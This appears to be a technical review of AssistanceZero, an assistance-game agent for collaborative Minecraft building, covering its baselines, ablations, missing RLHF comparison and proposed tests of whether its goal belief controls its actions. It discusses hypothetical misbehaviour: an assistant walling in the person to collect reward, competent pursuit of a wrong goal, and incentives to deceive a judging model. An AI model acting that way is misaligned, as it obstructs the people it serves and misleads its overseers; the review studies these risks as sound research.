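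Laidlaw and colleagues point out in a footnote that rewarding only the assistant's own actions has a serious drawback. The two players no longer share a reward, so this is no longer an assistance game, and the assistant may have a reason to stop the person from acting so that it can act instead. Suppose one correct block is left to place. The shared reward is the same whoever places it, but under the modified reward the assistant gets +1 if it places the block and 0 if the person does. The assistant might even gain by walling the person in. It would lose 1 point for each misplaced block but get the point back when it removed the block later, and in the meantime it could collect the reward for everything the person would have built. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report that any assistant did this, but assistance games are supposed to avoid this kind of incentive.

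So the two PPO assistants with the best results in the table solve an easier and less desirable problem. AssistanceZero learned from the shared reward, so the fairest comparison is with the PPO assistant that built 2.2%.

### Assistants trained by imitation

Laidlaw and colleagues also built two assistants by methods closer to how companies train language models.

The pretrained assistant corresponds to a code-completion tool. It is a network trained on recordings of 10,000 games that the behaviour-cloned builder played alone. The blueprint was removed from the recordings, so the network learned to predict the builder's next action without it. The assistant samples from these predictions at a low temperature of 0.3, which makes likely actions even more likely. If only two actions were possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, it would take the first 79% of the time. The assistant is meant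 to act when it is confident about what the person will do next, and otherwise not interfere.

The second assistant went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage of language-model training in which a model learns to imitate good responses written by people. This assistant learned to imitate the actions of the experienced player who had helped in nine of the recorded games. The researchers tuned this baseline carefully. They tried 540 combinations of settings, tested each for 100 games and then retested the best 20 for 1,000 games each.

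The comparison below uses the combined piKL model to simulate the person. This model builds faster than the behaviour-cloned builder, so these numbers can't be compared with the PPO results.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% ± 0.8 | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% ± 0.7 | 240 ± 4 | 2.3% ± 0.5 |
| SFT | 90.4% ± 0.7 | 241 ± 4 | 2.9% ± 0.3 |
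| AssistanceZero | 92.6% ± 2.4 | 179 ± 11 | 26.0% ± 3.3 |

AssistanceZero saved the human 66 actions, and the imitators saved 4 or 5. Its margins of error are at least about three times as wide as theirs, which suggests that it played closer to 100 games than the 1,000 given in the text. The difference in human actions is far too large for the wider margins to matter, but the difference in completion (92.6% against 90.4%) is within the margin of error.

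AssistanceZero also had an advantage because it trained with the same piKL builder used to test it. The researchers chose the SFT assistant's settings by testing it with the behaviour-cloned builder instead.

This comparison mostly measures the value of practice. All three assistants derive from the same 18 recorded games. The SFT assistant copies what one expert did in nine of them. AssistanceZero uses the recordings to create a simulated partner, then plays with that partner for millions of steps and learns each time what the intended house was. An end-to-end policy can practise in the same way, so AssistanceZero's lead over the imitators is not evidence that an explicit goal belief helps.

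### The study with real people

No assistant in the human study had been trained on the participants, so none had the advantage of being tested with a partner it was trained on. Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice build, they built it once alone, once with the SFT assistant, once with AssistanceZero, and once with an experienced Minecraft player who, like the assistants, couldn't see the blueprint.

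People get faster at building a house they have built before, so the order of conditions matters. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used a Latin square, in which each condition comes first, second, third and last equally often. Participants didn't know which assistant they had, or whether the assistants differed.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating, out of 5 (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
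| SFT | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided t-test, p < 0.05). In their comments, they praised how it learned from corrections and described the SFT assistant as no help at all.

The paper calls AssistanceZero "nearly as helpful" as the expert in a figure caption, but describes the remaining gap as sizeable in the main text. The main text is more accurate, since AssistanceZero covers only about 60% of the distance from the SFT assistant to the expert.

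This is good evidence that an assistant trained entirely on simulated people can help real ones. It is much weaker evidence about how the hybrid design compares with end-to-end training, because the study included no PPO assistant and the only end-to-end assistant it tested barely helped even in simulation. The participants were also easier to help than many users would be, because they had a fixed blueprint in front of them, had already built the house at least once, and had no reason to change their minds.

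### What the comparison isolates

AssistanceZero differs from the PPO assistants in several ways, any of which could account for its lead. It learns from labelled goals, it learns to predict the person's actions, its planner uses the goal belief, its policy head learns from search, and it trained for longer.

The researchers did test one of them. They gave PPO a goal-prediction head like AssistanceZero's and trained it with the same loss. Five pairs of PPO assistants differ only in whether they had this loss:

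| Memory | Reward | Block-placing loss | Built by the assistant, without goal loss | With goal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Own actions | Yes | 7.2% ± 1.0 | 2.8% ± 1.0 |
| No | Own actions | No | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 0.6% ± 0.9 |
| Yes | Own actions | Yes | 0.0% ± 0.1 | −1.1% ± 1.0 |
| No | Shared | Yes | 0.3% ± 0.3 | −3.0% ± 0.9 |
| Yes | Shared | Yes | −0.6% ± 0.2 | −0.3% ± 0.1 |

Adding the goal loss slightly improved results in two pairs and worsened them in three, so a goal-prediction head isn't enough by itself to make PPO work. It may not do harm either. Laidlaw and colleagues report 3.5% in one table and 0.0% in another for what looks like the same PPO assistant, trained without memory and rewarded only for its own actions. If that difference comes from variation between training runs, chance could explain most of the drop from 7.2% to 2.8%, but not the 20-point gap between PPO and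 AssistanceZero.

The test also leaves out the most important part of the hybrid design, which is using the predicted goal to choose actions. In these PPO assistants, the goal loss shapes the shared body of the network, but the assistant doesn't take the prediction as an input when it chooses an action, so it can predict the house correctly and still act in ways that don't fit that prediction.

One ablation of AssistanceZero removed the memory, and another removed the penalty on changed predictions. Neither removed the explicit belief while keeping the search, so they don't show whether the belief explains the difference in results between AssistanceZero and end-to-end training. AssistanceZero did just as well without search at test time, so extra computation during the game doesn't explain the difference, but search during training might.

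Then there is the amount of training. These figures follow from the published settings:

| | PPO assistant | AssistanceZero | PPO builder that sees the blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of play | 4.9 million | 8.2 million | 32 million |
| Simulated steps in search | 0 | About 820 million | 0 |
| Network updates | About 58,000 | 128,000 | About 188,000 |

AssistanceZero had 1.7 times as many steps of play as the PPO assistant and more than twice as many updates. More surprisingly, the PPO builder (last column) got 6.5 times as much play as the PPO assistant, even though the builder only had to copy a blueprint it could see and the assistant had to work out the blueprint. The PPO assistant may have stopped improving long before 4.9 million steps, in which case more training would not have helped, but the final scores don't show whether it did.

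Another sign that PPO may not have reached its potential is that the best PPO assistant has no LSTM, whereas AssistanceZero is useless without one. The PPO assistants evidently never learned to use the history, which makes them weak examples of end-to-end policies.

Zhang and colleagues' MindZero experiments separate the causes better. In their grid world, every version uses the same planner and only the source of the goal belief changes, so differences in speedup come from the belief. But the planner includes hand-written rules for giving way to the person and not blocking her path, which an end-to-end policy would have to learn. The experiments therefore show that a better belief helps a fixed planner, but not that combining the two beats end-to-end training.

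Theory also leaves open whether the hybrid is better. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a guarantee for repeated assistance games that holds when the assistant uses any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average shortfall against the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero. Such an algorithm can learn which replies earn reward without representing the person's goal. An assistant can therefore do well without an explicit belief in their one-round game, though house-building is much harder.

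### The missing RLHF baseline

RLHF is the method that Laidlaw and colleagues hope assistance games will replace, yet they didn't test it. They give three reasons:

- RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only agent, and MBAG has a second player.
- With language models, raters compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. The equivalent in MBAG would be to compare single actions, and more than half of these are usually movements. It is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up.
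- For language models, SFT alone often comes close to RLHF.

Single actions are hard to rate, but raters could compare half-minute clips of play instead. The argument about SFT is less convincing. It may hold for a large language model that already knows a great deal, but the SFT assistant in MBAG built only 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%, so further training could still have improved the SFT assistant a lot.

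RLHF typically starts from an SFT model and then applies reinforcement learning, often PPO, to a reward estimated from human ratings. In MBAG the true reward is known, so an easier substitute for RLHF would have been to start PPO from the SFT assistant and train it on that reward. PPO would then skip the early phase in which it learns not to build, and the result would probably overstate RLHF's performance, because RLHF has only an estimated reward. If AssistanceZero still performed better, the case against RLHF in MBAG would be much stronger.

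### No independent replication

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these results, later MBAG scores or a stronger end-to-end baseline for the game. The 2026 work on assistance games uses other tests, such as the two-shape task in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

The closest thing to a follow-up is a public demonstration described in Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*. People played Minecraft with an assistant based on the AssistanceZero set-up, and after each game the system trained an updated model on the recording. The announcement gives no measurements of how much the assistant helped, so the demonstration isn't a replication. Gensyn now lists BlockAssist as a legacy product and no longer actively maintains it.

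The central claim, that AssistanceZero beats end-to-end training by a wide margin, rests on results from one research group in one game. The code is public, so the claim is fairly easy to check, but nobody seems to have done so.

### A fairer scaling test

A better experiment would change one ingredient at a time. Five assistants would be enough to separate the main ones:

| Assistant | Learns from labelled goals | Acts on the stated belief | Learns from search |
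|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | No | No |
| PPO with a goal-prediction loss | Yes | No | No |
| PPO whose policy sees only the state and the belief | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search with a learned reward | No | No | Yes |
| AssistanceZero | Yes | Partly | Yes |

AssistanceZero gets a "partly" because its policy and value heads also see the history.

Search with a learned reward is the missing ablation. The network would predict the reward of each simulated step directly, as MuZero does, and the planner would use that prediction instead of the goal belief. The designer would have to train the reward prediction only on rewards the players actually received. If the network learned the reward of every possible placement, it would still be learning the goal belief in another form, because the expected reward for a placement determines the probability that the block is right.

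All five should have the same training houses, human model, shared reward and amount of tuning, and networks of about the same size. Each also needs several training runs, because the margins of error in the published PPO comparison seem to cover only the variation between test games.

Holding the amount of training fixed is less straightforward, because it can be measured in steps of play or in computation. AssistanceZero does far more computation per step of play, so with equal computation PPO could play far more games. If each simulated step in AssistanceZero's search takes about as much computation as one step of PPO's play, PPO could have had over 800 million steps instead of 4.9 million. The true figure would be lower, because real steps also require running the human model. Researchers should report both comparisons. Equal play matters more when the partner is a real person or a slow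 simulation such as piKL, and equal computation matters more when simulated partners run quickly.

To test whether the design scales, researchers could then repeat the experiment while varying the training budget, the number of training houses, the number of block types and the size of the grid, preferably one at a time. Doubling each side of the largest house would give it 4,608 locations instead of 576. If PPO catches up as the budget grows, the explicit belief mainly reduces the training needed. If AssistanceZero's lead grows with the complexity of the houses, that would be evidence that the hybrid scales better.

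The best end-to-end assistant should also play with real people, which no PPO assistant has done in MBAG. With 16 participants, the margin of error on AssistanceZero's helpfulness rating was 0.4 points. Halving that margin would take about 64 participants.

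## Testing whether the belief still controls behaviour

AssistanceZero helps just as much without its search, the only part of the agent that reads the goal belief. Laidlaw and colleagues switched the search off at test time and let the policy head choose every action. Over 1,000 games with the behaviour-cloned builder, the results hardly changed:

| AssistanceZero | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
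|---|---|---|---|
| With search, 20 simulations per move | 79.8% ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.0% ± 1.5 |
| Without search | 80.2% ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.3% ± 1.3 |

Without the search, the goal-prediction head can still output a belief at every step, but no other part of the agent uses it. If someone replaced that output with random numbers, the assistant would place the same blocks.

The assistant still takes the person's goal into account. It built more than a quarter of houses it had never seen, which it could hardly do without inferring something about them. The policy head was trained to imitate the search, and the search used the belief to estimate rewards, so the policy head may have learned to infer goals well. But someone who reads the stated belief can't tell whether the inference inside the policy head agrees with it.

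Equal averages don't prove that the two modes choose the same actions, since each could build 27% of a house but different parts of it. The test also used the same simulated builder the assistant had trained with, so the policy head had already been trained on that builder's behaviour. The search might still make a difference with an unusual person or house.

### Search often matters most during training

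Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues found a similar pattern in MuZero, which learns its own simulator, in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020). MuZero is only an analogue, because it has no human partner whose goal it must infer. The researchers ran it on eight tasks, including video games, Go and simulated robots, and scored each version from 0% (an untrained network) to 100% (full MuZero).

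| What the agent used its full search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looked one step ahead to compute its learning targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing the targets that the policy head imitates | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these and choosing actions at test time | 100% |

By the end of training, the policy head had captured most of the benefit of search. Search at test time was crucial only occasionally, as in Go on a small board and in Acrobot, which involves swinging up a jointed pendulum. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, Schrittwieser and colleagues found a consistent gap between MuZero's play with and without search throughout training. The MBAG result is therefore at one end of a known range and doesn't by itself suggest that training went wrong.

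### Ways around the belief

The policy head imitates the search only on histories that occur in training. On unfamiliar histories, the policy head and the goal-prediction head generalise differently. For example, if a person builds a checkerboard wall, the belief might reflect the pattern after six blocks while the policy head still proposes plain stone.

Turning the search back on doesn't necessarily fix this, because the policy head also decides which actions the search tries. Suppose the choice is between stone and wood at one location, and the policy head gives them probabilities $q$ and $p$. AssistanceZero assigns an untried action the average value found so far, so while the search has tried only stone, both materials have the same estimated value and the exploration bonus decides between them. After $N$ tries of stone, the search first tries wood when

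$$p\sqrt{N} > \frac{q\sqrt{N}}{1+N}, \quad \text{or} \quad N + 1 > \frac{q}{p}$$

If the policy head gives wood 4%, then $q/p = 24$, and a search with 20 simulations never tries wood, however strongly the goal belief favours it. For the search to choose wood, it must also try wood more often than stone. Even if wood turns out to be far better, the first try must come by about the tenth simulation, which requires a policy-head probability of about 9%. Training gives the belief more opportunity to change the action, because it uses 100 simulations and adds random noise to the policy head's proposals.

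The value head can also bypass the stated belief. It learns from rewards that the game computes from the true blueprint, so it can develop its own estimate of the goal. Suppose the stated belief is split evenly between stone and wood, so both have the same immediate expected reward. If the value head estimates 2.9 for the position after stone and 2.5 for the position after wood, the search will favour stone, and the stated belief won't explain why.

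Both heads read from the shared body of the network, which holds 64 numbers per location. The goal-prediction head reduces these to ten probabilities, but the policy head reads all 64, so it can bypass the belief. A bypass may be legitimate rather than a shortcut, because the 64 numbers can hold useful information that the probabilities leave out. For example, they could represent that a wall is either all stone or all wood, which a per-location belief cannot express. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal assistant needs only the state and the belief, but their proof applies to a full belief over goals, so an assistant restricted to the per-location version might do worse.

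Cues specific to the training games are more worrying. The network's input includes the time, so if the simulated person usually starts the roof around step 300, the assistant can learn to start roofing at step 300 without any evidence about the roof. It will then start too early when the person is slower. The network could also learn to recognise individual training houses. Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty to stop the goal-prediction head from overfitting to recent houses, but the penalty applies directly only to that head. The value head could still memorise how much reward each house offers.

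Nobody appears to have measured these routes in an assistant. The best available evidence comes from analogues: image classifiers with readable intermediate outputs, MuZero's learned model, agents that pursue the wrong goal in new environments, and a network that solves puzzles.

### Analogue: leaks in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first uses an input to predict concepts that people can understand, such as whether a bird has a red wing, and then predicts a label from those concepts. As *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains, the label should depend on the input only through the predicted concepts. Similarly, a hybrid agent's action should depend on the person's past behaviour only through the goal belief.

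The concept values often carry information beyond the concept itself. A network might output 0.81 for "red wing" when the bird is a cardinal and 0.83 when it is a tanager, and the second step can learn to use the difference. The paper treats this leakage as a form of shortcut learning and points out that people can no longer read 0.81 as the probability of a red wing.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train a concept bottleneck model. The label predictor can learn from the true concepts, it can learn from the predictions of an already trained concept predictor, or the two predictors can learn together. Joint training resembles BRACE, the shared-autonomy system whose task reward also changes its goal belief, so leakage is a particular concern there. In AssistanceZero, the policy head doesn't receive the belief, so training it doesn't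 favour putting extra information in the belief, but the policy head can bypass the belief when choosing actions.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also discusses bypasses. Some concept models give the label predictor a side connection to the input, so information can reach the predictor without passing through the concepts. Removing this connection can make the predicted labels much less accurate, so designers have a reason to keep it.

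*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more information each predicted concept carried about the label than its true value did. Three designs scored between 0.052 and 0.108. A fourth had the best score, 0.002, although it predicts the label from the image instead of from the concepts. A test that measures only extra information in the belief would also give AssistanceZero without search a good score, even though the belief has no effect on its actions. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the ranking of the first three designs is uncertain.

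*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every concept to yes or no before predicting the label. This would work badly for an assistant, because rounding turns both 55% and 95% confidence into "yes", and the assistant needs that difference to decide whether to wait.

### Analogue: MuZero's model away from its own policy

AssistanceZero's search needs beliefs about imagined histories, including some that its own play rarely produces. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied the equivalent problem in MuZero. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout. They then compared the model's predicted rewards with the true rewards for every possible sequence of four actions (eight in the pole task), starting from sampled states. The error tended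 to be larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose.

He et al. also let the search explore freely by replacing the policy head's probabilities with equal ones and the value head's estimates with the results of random simulated play. With MuZero's learned model, this search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and did much worse in the pole task than the same search with the true rules. They conclude that the policy head both saves time and keeps the search where the model is accurate.

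The value head has the same weakness. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search with one that tries every action in turn, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. The value head's estimates were probably poor for actions that the policy head seldom chooses.

If AssistanceZero is similar, its belief is least reliable when the policy head and the belief disagree most, since the search then has to simulate unfamiliar actions. Planning with a learned model can still help, though. In normal play, with all its parts working together, MuZero did substantially better with search than without it in all three of He and colleagues' tasks.

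### Analogue: competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this in agents trained on Procgen, a collection of games that automatically generates new levels to encourage generalisation. The agents still pursued the wrong goal when the researchers changed the games slightly. More varied training made this less likely because it helped the agents distinguish the true reward from things that usually accompany it.

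Suppose that in 99% of MBAG's training houses, the roof is made of the same material as the first block the person places. An assistant that always follows this rule might get 20 blocks wrong in each of the remaining houses. That averages only 0.2 wrong blocks per house across all of training, so training would do little to correct the rule.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their maximum regret instead. Regret is the gap between what an agent earns in an environment and the most it could have earned there. The roof rule has an average regret of 0.2 blocks but a maximum of 20, so this training would target it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately minimises average regret, but not training that approximately minimises maximum regret. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based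 methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomised environments, although they didn't always find the policy with the lowest maximum regret.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if the reward model used for planning has a systematic bias, predicting the effects of actions more accurately can make things worse, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently. In AssistanceZero, the goal belief supplies the reward model, so if the belief confidently expects the wrong roof, a better planner wouldn't fix the error and could make its effects worse.

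### Analogue: changing a plan inside a network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides the best template for testing a belief. It studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The network has no simulator or search algorithm, and its designers did not train it to output a plan.

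The researchers first looked for a plan in the network's memory. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would next step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would next leave it, and in which direction. Both did far better than similar probes that saw only the board. This showed that the information was in the network, but not that the network used it.

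They then edited the memory. Each probe has a vector for each answer, and adding that vector to the memory at a square pushes the network towards that answer for that square. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a direction that led onto the long one. They did this on 200 levels of each of two types and counted how often the network solved the level by the long route.

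| What had two routes | Success with probe vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The player | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The random vectors show how often an arbitrary disturbance produces the same behaviour. Their success varied widely between vectors, so a tester should try many.

This shows that a network without search can form and follow an internal plan, so AssistanceZero's policy head might also rely on a good internal belief about the house. But that belief could differ from the one the goal-prediction head outputs, so a tester has to check the output belief directly.

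### Overwriting the belief

A tester can change the stated belief and check whether the assistant's action changes to match. In AssistanceZero, this test must be run with the search on, because the belief affects actions only through the search.

Suppose the assistant is next to an empty location where stone and wood each have a probability of 50%. The tester multiplies the odds of wood against stone by 9, which raises wood to 90%. The network produces a new belief for every imagined history, so the tester has to apply the same change throughout the search tree, as if the assistant had one extra piece of evidence favouring wood by 9 to 1. A later belief of 10% wood would become 50%, for example. After the change, placing wood has an expected reward of +0.8 and placing stone has −0.8, so an assistant that follows its belief should switch to wood. As a control, the tester should make an equally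 large change to the belief about a block that doesn't matter to the current decision.

If the assistant switches to wood in the first case and carries on as before in the control, the belief controls this choice. If it keeps placing stone, the tester can find out what is blocking the belief:

- Give stone and wood the same policy-head probability, and leave its other proposals alone. If the assistant now places wood, the policy head was the obstacle.
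- Restore the policy head and give the positions after stone and wood the same value-head estimate. If the assistant now places wood, the value head was the obstacle.

Changing only these numbers is safer than removing a whole head, because the MuZero experiments suggest that a completely free search could fail for unrelated reasons. The tester should also run the search with 20, 100 and 500 simulations, since a belief that matters only in a long search has little influence in a real-time game.

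Without search, the tester has to edit the body of the network instead, as Bush and colleagues did. AssistanceZero's body keeps separate numbers for each location, so the method should carry over fairly easily. If an edit that raises the stated probability of wood also makes the policy head choose wood, the two heads probably rely on the same information. The stated belief would then help predict the assistant's next action, though it still wouldn't cause it. If the edit changes the belief but not the action, the policy head is using other information.

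### Comparing actions with the belief

A simpler test is to record ordinary games and check whether the assistant's actions make sense given its stated belief. Placing a block that is right with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $2p - 1$. Breaking it has an expected reward of $1 - 2p$, because removing any wrong block brings the house one action closer to completion. Doing nothing earns 0. If the assistant places wood where its stated belief is that wood has only a 5% chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.9, so the belief doesn't support the action.

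A few such actions could still be sensible. The assistant might test a doubtful block by placing it and seeing whether the person breaks it, or pass up the block with the highest expected reward because another is closer. A tester should therefore look for frequent placements with a clearly negative expected reward and ignore small differences between good options.

Agreement between the belief and the policy head is weak evidence that the belief controls behaviour, because the same history can lead both to favour stone even if neither affects the other. Games where the belief is wrong are more informative. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 decisions where the belief assigned 90% to stone and 10% to wood.

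| True material | Decisions | Assistant placed wood |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| Wood | 100 | 30 (30%) |

The belief was perfectly calibrated here, because stone was right 90% of the time. But the assistant placed wood 15 times as often when wood was right, so it had information about the goal that the belief about that location didn't contain. If the state and the stated belief fully determined its actions, then among decisions where both were the same, it would place wood about equally often whether or not wood was right. The decisions have to match in the whole state and the whole belief because the blocks already in place and the beliefs about other locations also carry information about the goal.

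### Calibration on new houses and new people

If the belief assigns 80% probability to each of many predictions about blocks, about 80% of those predictions should be right. In MBAG, houses can occupy only 576 of the 1,100 locations, so the network can be almost certain about the other 524. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to its predictions for the 576 locations, but only 70% of them are right. Averaging over the whole grid reduces the measured error from 20 percentage points to about 10. A tester should leave out the easy locations and treat each house as one observation, because the blocks within it are closely related.

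The test should first use houses from the test set with the usual simulated builder, to check whether the belief generalises to new goals. It should then use real people, to check whether the belief depends too much on the simulated builder's habits. For example, a network that expects fewer mistakes would become too confident if a person sometimes broke blocks by accident. The sixteen participants in the human study had assigned blueprints, so their goals are known. If recordings of their games exist, researchers could run the network on them without recruiting anyone.

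Good calibration wouldn't show that the belief controls behaviour, because the assistant might not use the belief when it acts, even if the belief is perfectly accurate. If calibration were poor, users couldn't take the assistant's percentages at face value, and any rule that depends on them, such as asking the user when it is less than 80% sure, would be less reliable.

### Coherence

The last test checks whether the assistant's predictions fit together. Suppose it gives stone a 50% probability at some location. It also predicts that the person's next block will be stone with probability 0.7 and wood with probability 0.3. If the tester adds each of these actions to the history and runs the network again, the belief in stone becomes 0.9 after stone and 0.1 after wood. The average of the later beliefs is

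$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66$$

Under Bayes' rule, this average must equal the current belief of 0.5.

At least one of the predictions is wrong, but the test can't tell which:

- If the later beliefs and the action probabilities are right, the current belief should be 0.66.
- If the current and later beliefs are right, the person should be equally likely to place stone and wood, because $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$.
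- If the current belief and the action probabilities are right, the later beliefs must change. Seeing stone could raise the belief to 71% at most, since $0.5 / 0.7 \approx 0.71$.

The mismatch also affects planning. If the assistant places stone, the block's average reward is $2 \times 0.66 - 1 = +0.32$ under the updated beliefs but 0 under the current belief.

A real test has to cover every action the person might take, including walking. The tester can sample actions from the human-action head and average the resulting beliefs. With numbers like those above, 100 samples give a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.16. The assistant should do nothing during the imagined step, so that its own action can't affect the belief.

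Unlike calibration, coherence can be checked without knowing the true goal, so an assistant could run the test while helping a real user and become more cautious when the gap is large. But a useless belief can easily pass the test, because a belief that stays at 50% whatever the person does is perfectly coherent.

### Which tests researchers have published

Laidlaw and colleagues report none of these four tests for AssistanceZero. Their comparison with and without search comes closest to one, but it shows only that the belief isn't necessary for good average performance at test time.

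A theorem by Farhadi and colleagues suggests a way to run the overwriting test on BRACE. Under its assumptions, the best amount of help falls as the belief becomes more uncertain. A tester could make the belief less certain, keep everything else the same, and check whether BRACE helps less.

Zhang and colleagues ran MindZero experiments in which they changed only the source of the goal belief, and the results are good evidence that the belief affects the actions. In their formulation, the planner receives only the current state and the weighted goals, so MindZero avoids AssistanceZero's main bypass. The goal probabilities could still be wrong, so the calibration and coherence tests matter more for MindZero than the overwriting test does.

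No hybrid assistant appears to have gone through all four tests. AssistanceZero's code and trained models are public, and the overwriting and coherence tests need only simulated games, so another research group could run both on it without recruiting participants.

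## Which promised properties survive learning

Assistance games are supposed to produce an assistant that asks or waits when information is worth the delay, accepts correction, gains nothing by deceiving the person, and does work that she wasn't about to do herself. The arguments for these properties assume an exact posterior and a perfect planner. AssistanceZero has a learned belief, a search of 20 simulations per move, and a policy head that can act without using the belief or the search, so showing that it has these properties takes separate evidence.

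### A best response to a simulated builder

Some results about assistance games concern the best possible pair of policies, in which the human and the assistant adapt to each other. Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero with one fixed human model, so it approximates a best response to that model and isn't half of such a pair. The human model, a simulated builder, plans as though the assistant will do nothing, so it never chooses a move to teach the assistant.

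This can lead to a worse division of work than the two could have reached together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pair earns 8 points a minute if the person outlines each wall and the assistant fills it in. The simulated builder doesn't outline walls, so the pair earns 4 points a minute if the assistant waits for outlines and 6 if it builds elsewhere. Training will favour building elsewhere, even if real users would happily learn to outline.

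AssistanceZero therefore isn't covered by the proof by Emmons and colleagues that some optimal pair never hides information from the human, or by the guarantee of correction in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. It also isn't subject to the 63% limit that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for efficient algorithms, because that limit applies to the joint optimum, not to a best response. They describe AssistanceZero as performing well in practice but having no proof of optimality.

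### Checking the four promises

| Promise | What the argument assumes | What AssistanceZero uses instead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks or waits | The belief will respond correctly to the person's next action, and the planner looks far enough ahead | The goal-prediction head's output on imagined histories, and the value head | None on questions; no measurements of waiting |
| Accepts correction | The true goal has a nonzero prior, and the human model is right | Whatever the network learned from simulated corrections | Recorded games and participants' comments |
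| Gains nothing by deception | Reward depends on the true goal | The true blueprint in training, but the learned belief in the search | No test |
| Complements the person | The assistant predicts her actions accurately | A human-action head trained on the simulated builder | Fewer human actions, in simulation and with real people |

The assistant in MBAG can't ask a question, because its only actions are moving, placing, breaking and doing nothing. It can wait and watch, but Laidlaw and colleagues don't report whether it waits more often when the person's next move would be informative. Another group could check this with the released model by comparing how often it does nothing when that move would be informative and when it wouldn't. The best evidence on asking comes from REVOIR, which weighs the benefit of each question against the user's effort. It shows that an explicit rule for asking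 can work with an untrained belief, but it doesn't show that training produces such a rule.

The assistant was observed learning from corrections, but no theorem guarantees that it will. Participants were impressed that it broke several incorrect blocks after they had broken one or two. Laidlaw and colleagues don't count how often this happened, or how often the assistant removed blocks that the person wanted to keep. The proof that a single correction is enough requires exact inference, a person who signals on purpose and a game in which every goal has its own signal. MBAG meets none of these conditions. It also has no off switch, so nobody has tested whether the assistant would accept shutdown.

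The argument about deception holds best in training, where the game computes the reward from the true blueprint. The search instead computes the reward from the goal belief. If the learned belief isn't coherent, some actions may lead to histories where the goal-prediction head is too confident, and the search then overestimates the reward that follows. Like deception, this favours actions that only appear good, but the error is in the planner's own estimates and no one else is misled. Training the value head on true rewards helps prevent this but doesn't rule it out.

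MBAG would be a poor test of whether an assistant deceives the person, because she can see every block. The risk is greater in the proposed version for language models, where a second language model judges whether the assistant completed the task. Laidlaw and colleagues say only that this gives "less incentive for deception", and they are right to be cautious, because an assistant that can fool the judge has the same incentive to deceive as one that can fool a human rater.

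Complementary action has by far the best support, because AssistanceZero reduced the work of both simulated and real people. But the benefit in simulation remained with the search switched off, so it doesn't depend on the explicit belief at test time.

### What a wrong belief can cost in one step

If an agent does act on its stated belief, a simple bound limits the damage from errors in that belief. Let $b$ be the exact posterior and $\hat b$ the belief the agent states. Their total variation distance, $\delta$, is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of goals:

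$$\delta = \max_{G \subseteq \Theta} |b(G) - \hat b(G)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\theta |b(\theta) - \hat b(\theta)|$$

For example, if the posterior gives 55% to stone and 45% to wood, and the agent states 50% for each, then $\delta = 0.05$.

Suppose that all possible rewards for one step lie in a range of width $W$. Changing $\hat b$ into $b$ means moving a total probability of $\delta$ from some goals to others, and this can change an action's expected reward by at most $W\delta$. Let $\hat a$ be the best action under the stated belief and $a^*$ the best action under the exact posterior. Then

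$$\mathbb{E}_b[R(a^*)] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat b}[R(a^*)] + W\delta \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat b}[R(\hat a)] + W\delta \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_b[R(\hat a)] + 2W\delta$$

The agent therefore loses at most $2W\delta$. If the reward for a placement ranges from −1 to +1, then $W = 2$, and an error of $\delta = 0.05$ loses the agent at most 0.2. The stone-and-wood example reaches this limit. The agent rates the two materials equally, so it may place wood, which is worth −0.1, when stone is worth +0.1.

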